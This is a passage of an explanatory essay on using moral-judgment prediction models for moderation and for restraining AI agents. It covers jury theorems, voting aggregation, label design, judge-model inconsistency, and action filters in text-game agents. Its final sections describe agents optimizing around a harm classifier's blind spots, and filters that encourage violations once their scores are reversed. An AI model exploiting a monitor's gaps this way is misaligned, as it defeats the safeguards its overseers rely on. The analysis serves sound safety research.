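- The members' chances of being right are independent, so that learning that one member is right doesn't make it any likelier that another is.

The probability that the majority is correct then increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. For 101 judges who are each right 55% of the time, it is the probability that at least 51 of them are right:

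Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 101. The sum is about 0.84. A group of people who are each only slightly better than a coin is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 such judges the figure is above 99.9%.

By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than its individual members if each is right slightly less than half the time. If each of the 101 judges is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. An operator who wants to use the theorem must therefore already know, from evidence other than the members' ratings, that the members tend to be right about this kind of question.

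The size of the majority also affects how strongly a vote indicates that an act is wrong. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time, whether the act is wrong or acceptable, and that the two are equally likely before the vote. Each vote for "wrong" multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each vote against divides them by the same number. A 51–50 vote therefore makes it only 55% likely that the act is wrong, whereas a 61–40 vote makes it more than 98% likely. An operator can't distinguish these cases using a model that learned only which side won.

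Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Members who rate comments privately, without talking to each other, are still not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such people share evidence, language, concepts and upbringing, so anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

A majority is less reliable when its members share a prejudice. Suppose that in two thirds of cases no prejudice is involved and each judge is right 65% of the time, while in the remaining third a shared prejudice lowers this to 35%. Each judge is then right 55% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, the majority of 101 such judges would be right in about 84% of cases. With the shared prejudice, it is right in only about 67%, because it is nearly always right when there is no prejudice and nearly always wrong when there is. Adding more judges would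 barely change this figure.

An operator might try to restore independence by looking separately at the cases that involve the prejudice. The judges' errors may well be independent within those cases, but each judge is more often wrong than right, so the theorem's competence condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It also describes a more realistic theorem, in which judges are competent more often than not but some circumstances mislead them. Larger groups are still more reliable under those assumptions, but even a very large group can be wrong.

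Condorcet's jury theorem applies only if a question has a correct answer before the vote, and some philosophers doubt that moral questions have correct answers at all. The answer doesn't have to be independent of all human attitudes, since a standard that society settled beforehand would do. But a relativist who says that the majority's disapproval makes an act wrong can't also cite the theorem, because the majority would then be right by definition.

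A moral prediction model adds its own errors to those of the people it predicts. If the majority is right 84% of the time, a model matches the majority 93% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the model's verdict is right about 80% of the time. Running the model again, or on a hundred paraphrases of the same comment, doesn't add independent human judgments.

How strongly a correct prediction of disapproval supports the claim that an act is wrong depends on the act. Tenants are good judges of whether drilling at midnight disturbs people, because it keeps them awake, so their nearly unanimous disapproval is strong evidence that it is inconsiderate. Their disapproval of a newly arrived minority's cooking is much weaker evidence of any wrong, because a shared prejudice could explain all of it.

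### Counting opinions as a fair procedure

A third defence of majority opinion holds even if the majority is wrong. Sometimes people have to make a decision although they disagree about what is right and nobody can prove the others wrong. Counting everyone's opinion equally then treats them all with respect, and gives the losers a reason to accept the result even though they still think it mistaken. This argument is much of the case for voting, and Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied it to machines in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*.

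Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them which of two groups it should kill. Each session had 13 choices. The groups varied in the number and kind of people and animals, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

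They first fitted a model to each person's choices. It describes an outcome as a list of 23 numbers, *x*, such as the number of elderly men or dogs who would die, and a person's preferences as a list of 23 weights, *β*. The person's liking for the outcome is the weighted sum *β*·*x* plus some random noise, so the probability that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

Φ(*β*·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The researchers chose the weights that made each person's actual choices most probable. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million people, and had the system pick whichever outcome scored highest under the average. They proved that, given this averaged model, many common voting rules would make that outcome a winner, or at least tie it for first place. They meant the system only for emergencies in which every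 technical way out and every legal constraint had failed to settle what to do.

In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model's choice matched the estimated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but this doesn't show that the choices were morally right, or even that the 1.3 million people would have voted that way, since each person's model was based on about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and five options, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of that noise to cancel out. Hasty errors might, but a prejudice that visitors share won't, for the same reason that it defeats Condorcet's theorem.

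The averaging may also be unfair to minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a simplified population of two groups, each with a single set of weights. They found that even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If the minority is 30% of the population and the two sets of weights are at right angles, so that the groups disagree about half of all choices, the minority wins about 26% of the disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins about 13%.

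Averaging people's answers serves minorities even worse when people answer strategically. The majority can always exaggerate its views enough to make the average match what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning that each group gives fixed answers and neither would gain by changing them. An alternative is to pick a person at random and follow her preferences, which gives minorities their proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie, but critics object that it leaves too much to chance. Training labels that record only the majority's verdict disadvantage minorities more than averaging does, because a united minority of 30% loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

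A more basic objection is that the visitors weren't voting. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the website was originally meant to help them understand how people make ethical decisions, and that they later realised its data could also be used to automate such decisions. A fair vote requires that the people bound by the result can take part, know what they are deciding, hear the other side, and change the result later. The website's visitors were self-selected, and the pedestrians whom a car might hit had no particular say, so even a perfect prediction of the visitors' judgments wouldn't have the authority of a vote.

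The objection has less force against a later project that used the same approach to help a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. Because the voters were well informed and had a stake in the outcome, the process was much closer to a committee deciding its own affairs.

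On the procedural view, a correct prediction of disapproval supports very little by itself. The forum's operator can use it to judge how a vote would probably go, which may be a good reason to hold one. If the members did vote for a rule, they might be bound by it because they had a fair say, even if the act it prohibits is otherwise harmless.

### Conventions and moral opinions

Some norms give people a reason to follow them because most others do. If nearly everyone in a country drives on the left, a driver there ought to drive on the left, because driving on the right would endanger people. Explaining this doesn't require relativism, since the principle that one shouldn't endanger others is the same everywhere and local practice determines how to follow it. Kagan makes this point about societies that show respect or divide up work in different ways. Their members have different duties,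 but those duties can come from the same underlying principles.

One way to recognise a convention of this kind is to ask whether the reason for following it would change if the practice changed. If everyone else started driving on the right tomorrow, a driver would have a reason to switch too. But children would be hurt just as much by beatings if everyone came to approve of them, so the reason against beating children would remain. The number of people who hold an opinion about beating children doesn't affect whether that opinion is correct.

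Conventions usually depend on what people do, whereas moral prediction models mostly learn what people disapprove of. Disapproval of driving on the right is still a good clue to the local practice. But where practice and approval conflict, as with the bicycles in the hallway, people who use the prediction to infer the practice will get it wrong.

Offensive language is a harder case because what counts as offensive depends partly on convention. A word can be an insult in one place and a greeting in another, and someone who knows that her neighbours will hear it as contempt has a reason not to use it on them. Here a correct prediction of offence supports the Wrongness premise fairly directly, because people shouldn't demean one another. It supports the premise much less when members are offended because they already believe that something is wrong. If they are upset that a man mentions his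 husband in a post about a broken lift, their distress is real, but it comes from their belief that his marriage is wrong and so can't be evidence for that belief. The judge Patrick Devlin and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart famously disagreed about whether a community may nevertheless suppress what it finds immoral.

The forum's operator could use this difference when deciding how to handle a flagged comment. If the comment is in the wrong section or uses a word that members take as a slur, their reaction is a large part of what makes it objectionable, so a good prediction of that reaction is very useful. If the comment defends an unpopular opinion about marriage, religion or the rent, someone has to consider whether the members are right to object.

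## The difference between judging an act and finding that a rule was broken

A comment may break no rule even when members are right to object to it. The Violation premise is that judging an act unacceptable can replace finding that someone broke an enforceable rule. An operator can easily miss this substitution, because a rater who marks a comment "unacceptable" may be answering any of several questions. Suppose a tenant posts, "Nine days without a lift, and the manager is a lying bastard."

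1. Does the comment have a certain feature? It contains a swear word and an accusation of lying.
2. Is it bad? That may depend on whether the manager lied.
3. Does it break this forum's rule? A rule against abusing other members wouldn't cover a manager who isn't a member.
4. Does it deserve a sanction? Members might forgive someone who has carried her shopping up eight floors for nine days.
5. Should this body impose the sanction? The manager's own company runs the forum.

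A "yes" to one question doesn't answer the others. The label "unacceptable" doesn't show which question the rater was answering, so a model trained on such labels learns a mixture of answers to different questions.

### Features and violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people don't always judge a rule to be broken when they judge that the features it prohibits are present. An engineer might try to avoid the moral questions by asking raters only whether a comment contains a threat or an obscenity, and writing code that counts any "yes" as a violation. Even if the rule prohibits exactly those features, the results may not match people's judgments of whether it was broken.

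The researchers invented four rules, each prohibiting anything with at least one of three features. For each rule, they gathered 2,000 photographs or comments and paid crowdworkers to label them. One group, which never saw the rule, answered a yes-or-no question about each feature, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule, decided whether each item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people from each group labeled each item, giving 40,000 verdicts per group for each rule.

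If the two methods were interchangeable, about the same share of labelers would find a violation with either one. The last column shows the difference between the two shares, regardless of which was higher, averaged across objects.

| Code | Features that break it | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 |
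| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | About 20 |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and the like; threats; obscene language | About 10 |

The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, by an average of 15 to 20 points for meals and pets and less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

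The two groups usually differed more over borderline objects. Balagopalan and colleagues called an object contentious if its feature labels showed at least 20% disagreement. The groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of all meals and 63.3% of the contentious ones. For comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%, which could be due to chance, since a test at the 5% level can flag up to one object in twenty when there is no real difference. The evidence that the methods differ for comments is a small but clear difference in the average over all 2,000.

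The researchers tested whether people who read the rule answered differently because they had more context, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not for a night out. They asked a third group the feature questions with a hint about the purpose, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct violation judgments on as many as half of the contentious objects. For meals and pets, the hint had no significant effect on average. For comments, it increased the share of objects with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. In further checks on part of the data, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking the feature questions first.

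Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a bad description, but finding that it breaks the pet code could force its owner to move. Part of the gap could also come from errors adding up across the feature questions. A labeler who wrongly answers "yes" to each of three questions 5% of the time, independently, will find a violation in about 14% of objects that have none of the features. Such errors can't explain the whole gap, because labelers who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

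### What models learn from feature labels

The researchers next trained models on each kind of label and compared their predictions with direct violation judgments on new objects. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives in all four settings. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on violation labels instead raised it by 5.5%. The results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and the difference was not significant in some tests.

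Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train systems to judge violations using feature labels, because these labels are cheap and often already exist. They give toxicity classifiers as an example. Few developers disclose how they collected their labels, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

The experiment has several limits. The labelers were all crowdworkers in the United States or Canada, and their labels had no real consequences for anyone. None of the rules depended on intent or specialist knowledge. The researchers chose objects that arguably had at least one prohibited feature, so borderline cases were probably more common than in ordinary use. Moderators who apply longer rules to real people might be more cautious than these labelers, or less cautious after reviewing hundreds of comments in a day. The models are also old, but a newer model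 that learned from the same feature labels would probably overpredict violations too.

### Detailed guidelines

An operator might hope to solve the problem by giving labelers better instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, labelers give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a single view that the dataset's creators have written down. A company that wants a model to apply its content policy needs prescriptive labels.

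The researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group, given detailed guidelines, answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Any two members of the first group agreed on 74% of posts on average, compared with 94% in the second. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the groups scored 0.20 and 0.78. The third group answered the second group's question with only a short definition of hate speech, and scored 0.15. The higher agreement in the second group therefore came from the detailed guidelines rather than the mention of criteria.

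Both teams use the word "descriptive", but they draw the line in different places:

| Question to the labeler | Term in Röttger and colleagues | Term in Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this post break the rule against hate speech? | – | Normative |

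Balagopalan and colleagues class the question about criteria as descriptive because it asks whether a post has a certain property, not whether it breaks a rule. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, since a moderator who knows that the criteria are the platform's policy also knows that a post meeting them breaks the rules. Röttger and colleagues also measured how much labelers agree with one another, whereas Balagopalan's team measured how often they find a violation. Labelers with good guidelines could agree almost perfectly about which posts meet the criteria and still find fewer violations if asked directly whether the posts break the rules.

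### Wrongness and punishment

Someone who has broken a rule may still not deserve a particular penalty, and people consider different things when they judge how wrong an act was and how much to punish it. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine under Massachusetts law. The other hits and kills a girl playing in the snow, and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison. Their behavior seems equally wrong, but it seems absurd to give either man the other's penalty.

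Cushman tested this intuition with short stories in which he separately varied whether a person believed her act would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether harm occurred. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and his hand is or isn't burned. Separate groups of 160 people each answered one question about such stories on a seven-point scale. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

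| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much should she be punished? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Whether anyone was hurt barely affected judgments of wrongness, but it explained a fifth of the variation in punishment.

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Mental states* that people who learn of a severe harm tend to infer that whoever caused it was careless. Outcomes therefore affect punishment partly by changing what people believe about the offender's state of mind, but they also have a direct effect that remains after researchers account for perceived negligence. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports that the effect of outcomes on blame fell by half when the same people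 judged both the lucky and the unlucky version of a case, but punishment remained sensitive to the outcome whether people judged one version or both.

A model that predicts wrongness can be accurate and still be a poor guide to penalties. Suppose two tenants each post, on equally weak evidence, that a neighbour has been stealing parcels. Nobody replies to the first post, but after the second, someone breaks the neighbour's window. A model that sees only the text will give the posts similar scores, which may match how wrong members think they were. Members may still want a harsher penalty for the second author, and the company will have to decide whether bad luck should count against her.

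The text may not reveal the authors' intentions either. Guglielmo (2015) points out in *Moral judgment as information processing* that Cushman's stories made each character's beliefs and desires obvious, whereas people usually have to infer them.

### From responsibility to a decision

A general-purpose language model can agree with people about who is responsible and still make a different decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning switched on. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of harmful behavior, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. The models rated B's responsibility for this behavior at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people in an earlier study.

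In related scenarios, the researchers asked who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, compared with 9.4% of responses from models with extended reasoning and 24.7% from the other models. Most model configurations chose to allocate the kidney at random in nearly every response. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). The researchers then read the written reasoning from cases where a model had rated B highly responsible but chose random allocation. In most of these cases, the model acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside in the name of fairness or equal treatment.

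The models aren't necessarily wrong. Hosseini and colleagues don't endorse the human answer, and they note that there is no consensus on whether a patient's behavior should affect who gets care. Denying someone a kidney also isn't a punishment, and the scenarios leave out most of what a transplant team would consider. But the study shows that agreement on responsibility can be a poor guide to agreement on what to do about it. A company that tested a model only on whether members were to blame for their comments would learn little about which members the model would suspend. The model could also be harsher than people, as Llama 4 Scout was when it gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time.

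### Collecting labels for the actual decision

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers train models that judge violations using people's direct judgments of whether a rule was broken, collected under carefully designed conditions. An operator's simplest step is to test its model against such judgments from its own setting. The tenants' forum could show a few hundred old comments to people who know its rules and ask which comments break them. The company would then learn, before suspending anyone, whether the model flags many comments that these people would leave up.

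Direct violation labels cost more because each judgment takes longer, but the difference can be small. The researchers paid about $24,000 before tax for all the labels in their four datasets, or roughly five cents each time a labeler assessed an object. People who know a long rulebook would charge more. Violation labels can also become outdated when the rule changes, whereas an operator can often reuse feature labels under a new rule by changing a line of code.

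Direct judgments aren't a perfect standard either, because people sometimes deny that a rule was broken to avoid blaming the person who broke it. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw told 150 people stories about characters who broke a rule through no fault of their own. In one, a driver is doing 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because her faulty speedometer shows 55. Only 56% of participants said that the character in their story broke the rules. When they asked another 58 people to choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose the first. Some of the leniency in Balagopalan's experiment may have a similar cause. If so, feature labels would sometimes be a better guide than direct judgments to what the rule covers. An operator can reduce this problem by asking separately whether the author broke the rule and whether she is to blame.

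It is hard to keep labelers' moral opinions out of their judgments about whether a rule was broken. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, asked 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland to judge whether people had violated various rules. One rule admitted only trained personnel to part of a power plant, for safety in one version and to hide inhumane research in another. Acting against a rule's purpose raised violation ratings by about 2 points on a seven-point scale when the purpose was good, but by a statistically insignificant 0.35 when it was bad. Ratings of whether someone had broken the rule correlated at 0.60 with ratings of whether they had done "a bad thing". In later experiments, participants under time pressure followed the rule's wording less closely than those who had to wait before answering. Crowdworkers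 and moderators usually work fast, so their violation labels probably reflect a good deal of moral disapproval.

The correlation gives the Violation premise some support, since a model that predicts disapproval will often also predict what people say about violations. But a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and it may arise partly because people misapply rules to acts they dislike. Still, it is sometimes reasonable to consider a rule's purpose. If a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in clean slippers doesn't defeat that purpose, whether or not slippers count as shoes.

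An operator could also ask a language model directly whether a comment breaks the rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' verdicts correlated very highly with people's in experiments of this kind. Models have done less well on more complicated material. In *PROBE* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents comply with policies, two authors labelled about 200 cases and found violations in 20% of them. A language model found violations in 77%, wrongly flagging 121 cases and missing four violations.

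Even the number of rules in the prompt can change the verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its own models. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when the prompt contained all 57 instead of one at a time. Nearly all these changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin is generally considered safe for 10-year-olds and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violation when it contained the full set. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the models more consistent and two less so. Training can reduce the inconsistency,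 but someone must first decide which reading of the rules is correct.

Accurate violation labels still don't show whether suspension is the right penalty or whether the company should impose it. To predict what people would consider a fair penalty, the company would have to ask labelers specifically about suspension and show them the whole thread, the author's record and what happened afterwards. Even then, the model would only predict a finding, whereas a moderator who finds a violation can identify the rule and the words that broke it, which gives the author something to dispute. The models in Balagopalan's experiment provided some of this information, because they also predicted which prohibited features were present. With a similar model, the company could tell a suspended tenant that the system had predicted that her post contained a threat, and she could reply that "I'd kill for a working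 lift" was not a threat.

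## Using a moral score to restrain a machine's own actions

An operator can avoid many of the difficulties of suspending people by applying a moral score only to a machine's own actions. If software that plays a game or books repairs for the tenants is about to do something harmful, a filter can block that one action. Nobody is punishing the software, so the operator doesn't have to show that it broke a published rule or deserves a penalty. A developer also needs little special authority to decide what its own product may do. The Violation, Coercion and Authority premises therefore matter much less here. The model must still predict well, the acts it flags must be worth preventing, and the filter must keep working as the machine learns.

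### From a score to a veto

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) shows in detail how a model that predicts moral judgments can be used to control an agent's actions. The researchers built a test environment, Jiminy Cricket, from 25 text adventure games by Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open door", and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading the games' source code, which runs to more than 400,000 lines, and labelling the places where an action helps or harms someone. They graded harms from 1 to 3, with lying and trespassing at 1, theft and injury at 2, and murder and torture at 3. Such acts often go unpunished in the games or even earn points. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral according to these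 labels.

The agent that plays the games, called CALM, chooses commands in two steps. A language model proposes some candidates, and a second network then estimates the value of each one, *Q*(*c*, *a*), meaning the future points the agent can expect from taking action *a* in situation *c*. The network learns these values by trial and error. Hendrycks and colleagues added a filter that changes them to

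*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − *γ* × 1[*f*(*a*) > *τ*].

Here *f*(*a*) is a score for how immoral the action is. It comes from RoBERTa-large, a language model that the researchers trained further on the everyday scenarios in ETHICS. The threshold *τ* is 0.39. The bracketed term equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only flagged actions lose *γ* from their value. The researchers set *γ* at 10, which they say "effectively bans" the flagged actions.

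A penalty of 10 amounts to a ban because of how CALM picks among its candidates. It draws one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^*Q*, so small differences in value become large differences in probability. Suppose the agent is in a shop and has three candidates, with these invented values and scores:

| Command | Value | Chance without filter | Moral score | Value with filter | Chance with filter |
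|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the lamp | 4 | 84.4% | 0.80 | −6 | 0.02% |
| Ask about the lamp | 2 | 11.4% | 0.05 | 2 | 73.1% |
| Leave the shop | 1 | 4.2% | 0.02 | 1 | 26.9% |

The filter reduces theft from the agent's usual choice to about one in 4,000 tries. A score of 0.40 would have had the same effect as 0.80, and a score of 0.38 would have had no effect.

The filter's only input is the word "I" followed by the command, so "I take the lamp." gets the same score whether the lamp is abandoned in a cave or belongs to the shopkeeper.

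### What the filter achieved

The researchers measured immorality by adding up the grades of all the harms an agent caused to others in one playthrough. They measured progress as the percentage of available points the agent earned. The table gives averages over all 25 games.

| Agent | Immorality | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Filter with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Filter with soft scores | 2.42 | 3.08 |
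| Points deducted after a flagged act | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Filter with perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

The filter reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but its tables support only 39%. The mistake may come from dividing the difference by the filtered figure instead of the unfiltered one, which gives about 65%.

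The filter with perfect labels, which used the students' own labels instead of the classifier's scores, nearly eliminated immoral acts. The ordinary filter achieved only about two fifths of that reduction, so most of the remaining harm came from mistakes by the classifier, which was only 63.4% accurate on the hard ETHICS test of common-sense morality. A more accurate classifier would probably have improved the filter.

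Soft scores did worse on both measures. They lowered the agent's value for an action by *γ* × *f*(*a*), so a harmless command with a score of 0.3 lost 3 from its value, enough to make the agent usually avoid it. The threshold removes this noise by ignoring low scores. Deducting points after a flagged act also worked less well than the filter, because the agent had to commit the act before it could learn from the deduction. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that deductions can account for an action's consequences, which the filter can't.

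The small loss of progress is less reassuring than it seems, because every agent in the study earned less than 4% of the available points and hardly reached the parts of the games where winning requires harming someone. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts but still score 14.12 for immorality, so finishing these games apparently requires a good deal of theft and violence.

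Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, found a much larger cost with more capable agents. They used MACHIAVELLI, a later benchmark of 134 text games with similar labels, and tested their method on ten of the games. Their classifiers, one for each kind of violation, were 88.8% accurate on average. Instead of banning actions, they mixed two sets of probabilities:

*π*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) × *P*agent(*a*) + *α* × *P*classifier(*a*),

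where *P*agent favours actions that earn points, *P*classifier favours actions that the classifier scores as harmless, and *α* sets the balance. With *α* at 0.5, total violations fell from 162 to 100, on a scale where an agent playing at random scores 100. But the share of available points fell from 29.7% to 15.6%, not far above the random agent's 12.0%. Some of the improvement may simply have come from playing less purposefully. An agent with a penalty built into its training, much like Jiminy Cricket's filter, scored 106 on violations and still earned 27.7% of the points.

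With the newer method, each version of the agent was meant to avoid only one kind of violation, and it reduced that kind more than the totals suggest. Deception, for example, fell from 142 to 79. But suppressing one kind could encourage another: agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in the games. Mujtaba and colleagues also showed that reversing the sign of the classifiers' scores made an agent with moral training commit more violations, so whoever controls the settings of such a filter can make it encourage the violations it was meant to prevent.

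### Changing what the agent proposes

The Jiminy Cricket filter acts after the language model has proposed its commands. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues moved the moral score to an earlier step in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022). The language model in their agent, GALAD, learned to propose fewer harmful commands.

The researchers trained this model on commands from transcripts of other games. Delphi estimated the probability that each command was bad in its context, and the researchers multiplied the command's training weight by one minus that probability. A command rated 90% likely to be bad therefore counted a tenth as much as one rated certain to be acceptable. The finished model is about a hundredth of Delphi's size, so the agent can use what Delphi learned without running Delphi on every turn. Unlike the Jiminy Cricket filter, the model was also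 trained on judgments that took the scene into account.

In the Jiminy Cricket games, GALAD's average harmfulness was 1.26 and its progress was 3.76%, compared with 1.48 and 3.39% for the older filter. (These figures ignore the severity grades, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.) The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in harm, but this is harm relative to progress, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%. Adding a filter based on a smaller version of Delphi didn't help, but a filter using the benchmark's own labels reduced harmfulness to 0.45, so prediction errors were still a major limit. When the researchers reversed the training to favour commands that Delphi judged bad, the agent did more harm and made less progress, so harming others wasn't a general shortcut to points in these games, at least for agents at this level.

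GALAD's approach is harder to check than a filter. A developer can log every command a filter blocks, along with its score, and review the log for false positives, but there is no such record of commands the model has learned not to propose.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tested the labels by showing crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. The crowdworkers agreed with the label of good or bad only 67% of the time, and with the full label, including severity and who was affected, 24% of the time. The filter is therefore "perfect" only by the standard of the students who wrote the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed coding of moral judgments raises the question of whose perspective it represents, and they "strongly discourage" using their framework in deployed systems.

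### Setting the threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 0.39 because the classifier then wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable commands in a test set. This makes filters based on different classifiers comparable, but it doesn't consider how much each kind of mistake matters. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard alternative, which is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. The costs can be written in a table:

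| | The act is acceptable | The act is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Block or ban | *a* | *d* |
| Allow | 0 | *b* |

If *s* is the probability of a violation, blocking costs (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *d* on average, and allowing costs *s* × *b*. Blocking is cheaper when

*s* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *d*).

If a correct block does no harm, then *d* is 0 and the rule is the same as in the tenants' forum, where the threshold was 0.9 when a wrongful suspension was nine times as bad as a missed offence (*a* = 9 and *b* = 1). At a probability of 0.8, the average harm would be 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from blocking and 0.8 from allowing, so the operator should allow the act. At 0.95, it would be 0.45 from blocking and 0.95 from allowing, so the operator should block the act.

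The threshold for vetoing a machine's action can usually be lower than the threshold for penalizing a person, because a mistaken veto does less harm. A person wrongly banned from the forum loses contact with neighbours and perhaps some of her reputation, whereas an agent that can't use one command tries another. If a wrongful veto is a ninth as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 0.1.

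The two cases also differ in *d*, because a correct ban harms the person, while a correct veto doesn't harm the machine. If the harm to the person is 0.5 in the example above, the threshold for a ban rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If it is greater than the harm of leaving the violation alone, no probability is high enough to justify a ban. Under some theories of punishment, deserved suffering doesn't count as a harm, so *d* would be 0 for people too.

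Vetoing a machine's actions can still harm people who depend on them. Suppose the company's repair software refuses to send a plumber into an empty flat because entering without permission scores as trespassing. If a pipe has burst, the leak may damage the home of the tenant downstairs. False positives also accumulate over a long task. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent, a plan that needs ten particular acceptable actions will get through only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A developer should therefore consider whether the machine has another way to do its job before setting a low threshold.

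The rule also requires *s* to be an accurate probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't. The Jiminy Cricket classifier learned from ETHICS scenarios, and violations may be much rarer or more common among game commands, so its scores may not be accurate probabilities there. If they were, a threshold of 0.39 would mean that a wrongful veto was about two thirds as bad as a missed violation.

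### How optimization finds a scorer's mistakes

A filter can become less effective as the agent learns, even if the classifier and the rules stay the same. Suppose an agent has 100 ways to finish a task. Eighty are harmless and earn 1 point each, and 20 are harmful shortcuts that earn 2 points each. A classifier blocks 18 of the shortcuts and none of the harmless options. An agent that chooses at random among the remaining 82 options will take a harmful shortcut about 2% of the time, but one that has learned which permitted options earn the most points will take one every time.

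The second agent can exploit the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier, because it picks whichever option earns the most, and the two shortcuts the classifier missed are the highest-earning options left. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful options can therefore offer no protection against an agent that searches thoroughly. False positives don't have the same effect, because a blocked harmless option earns the agent nothing.

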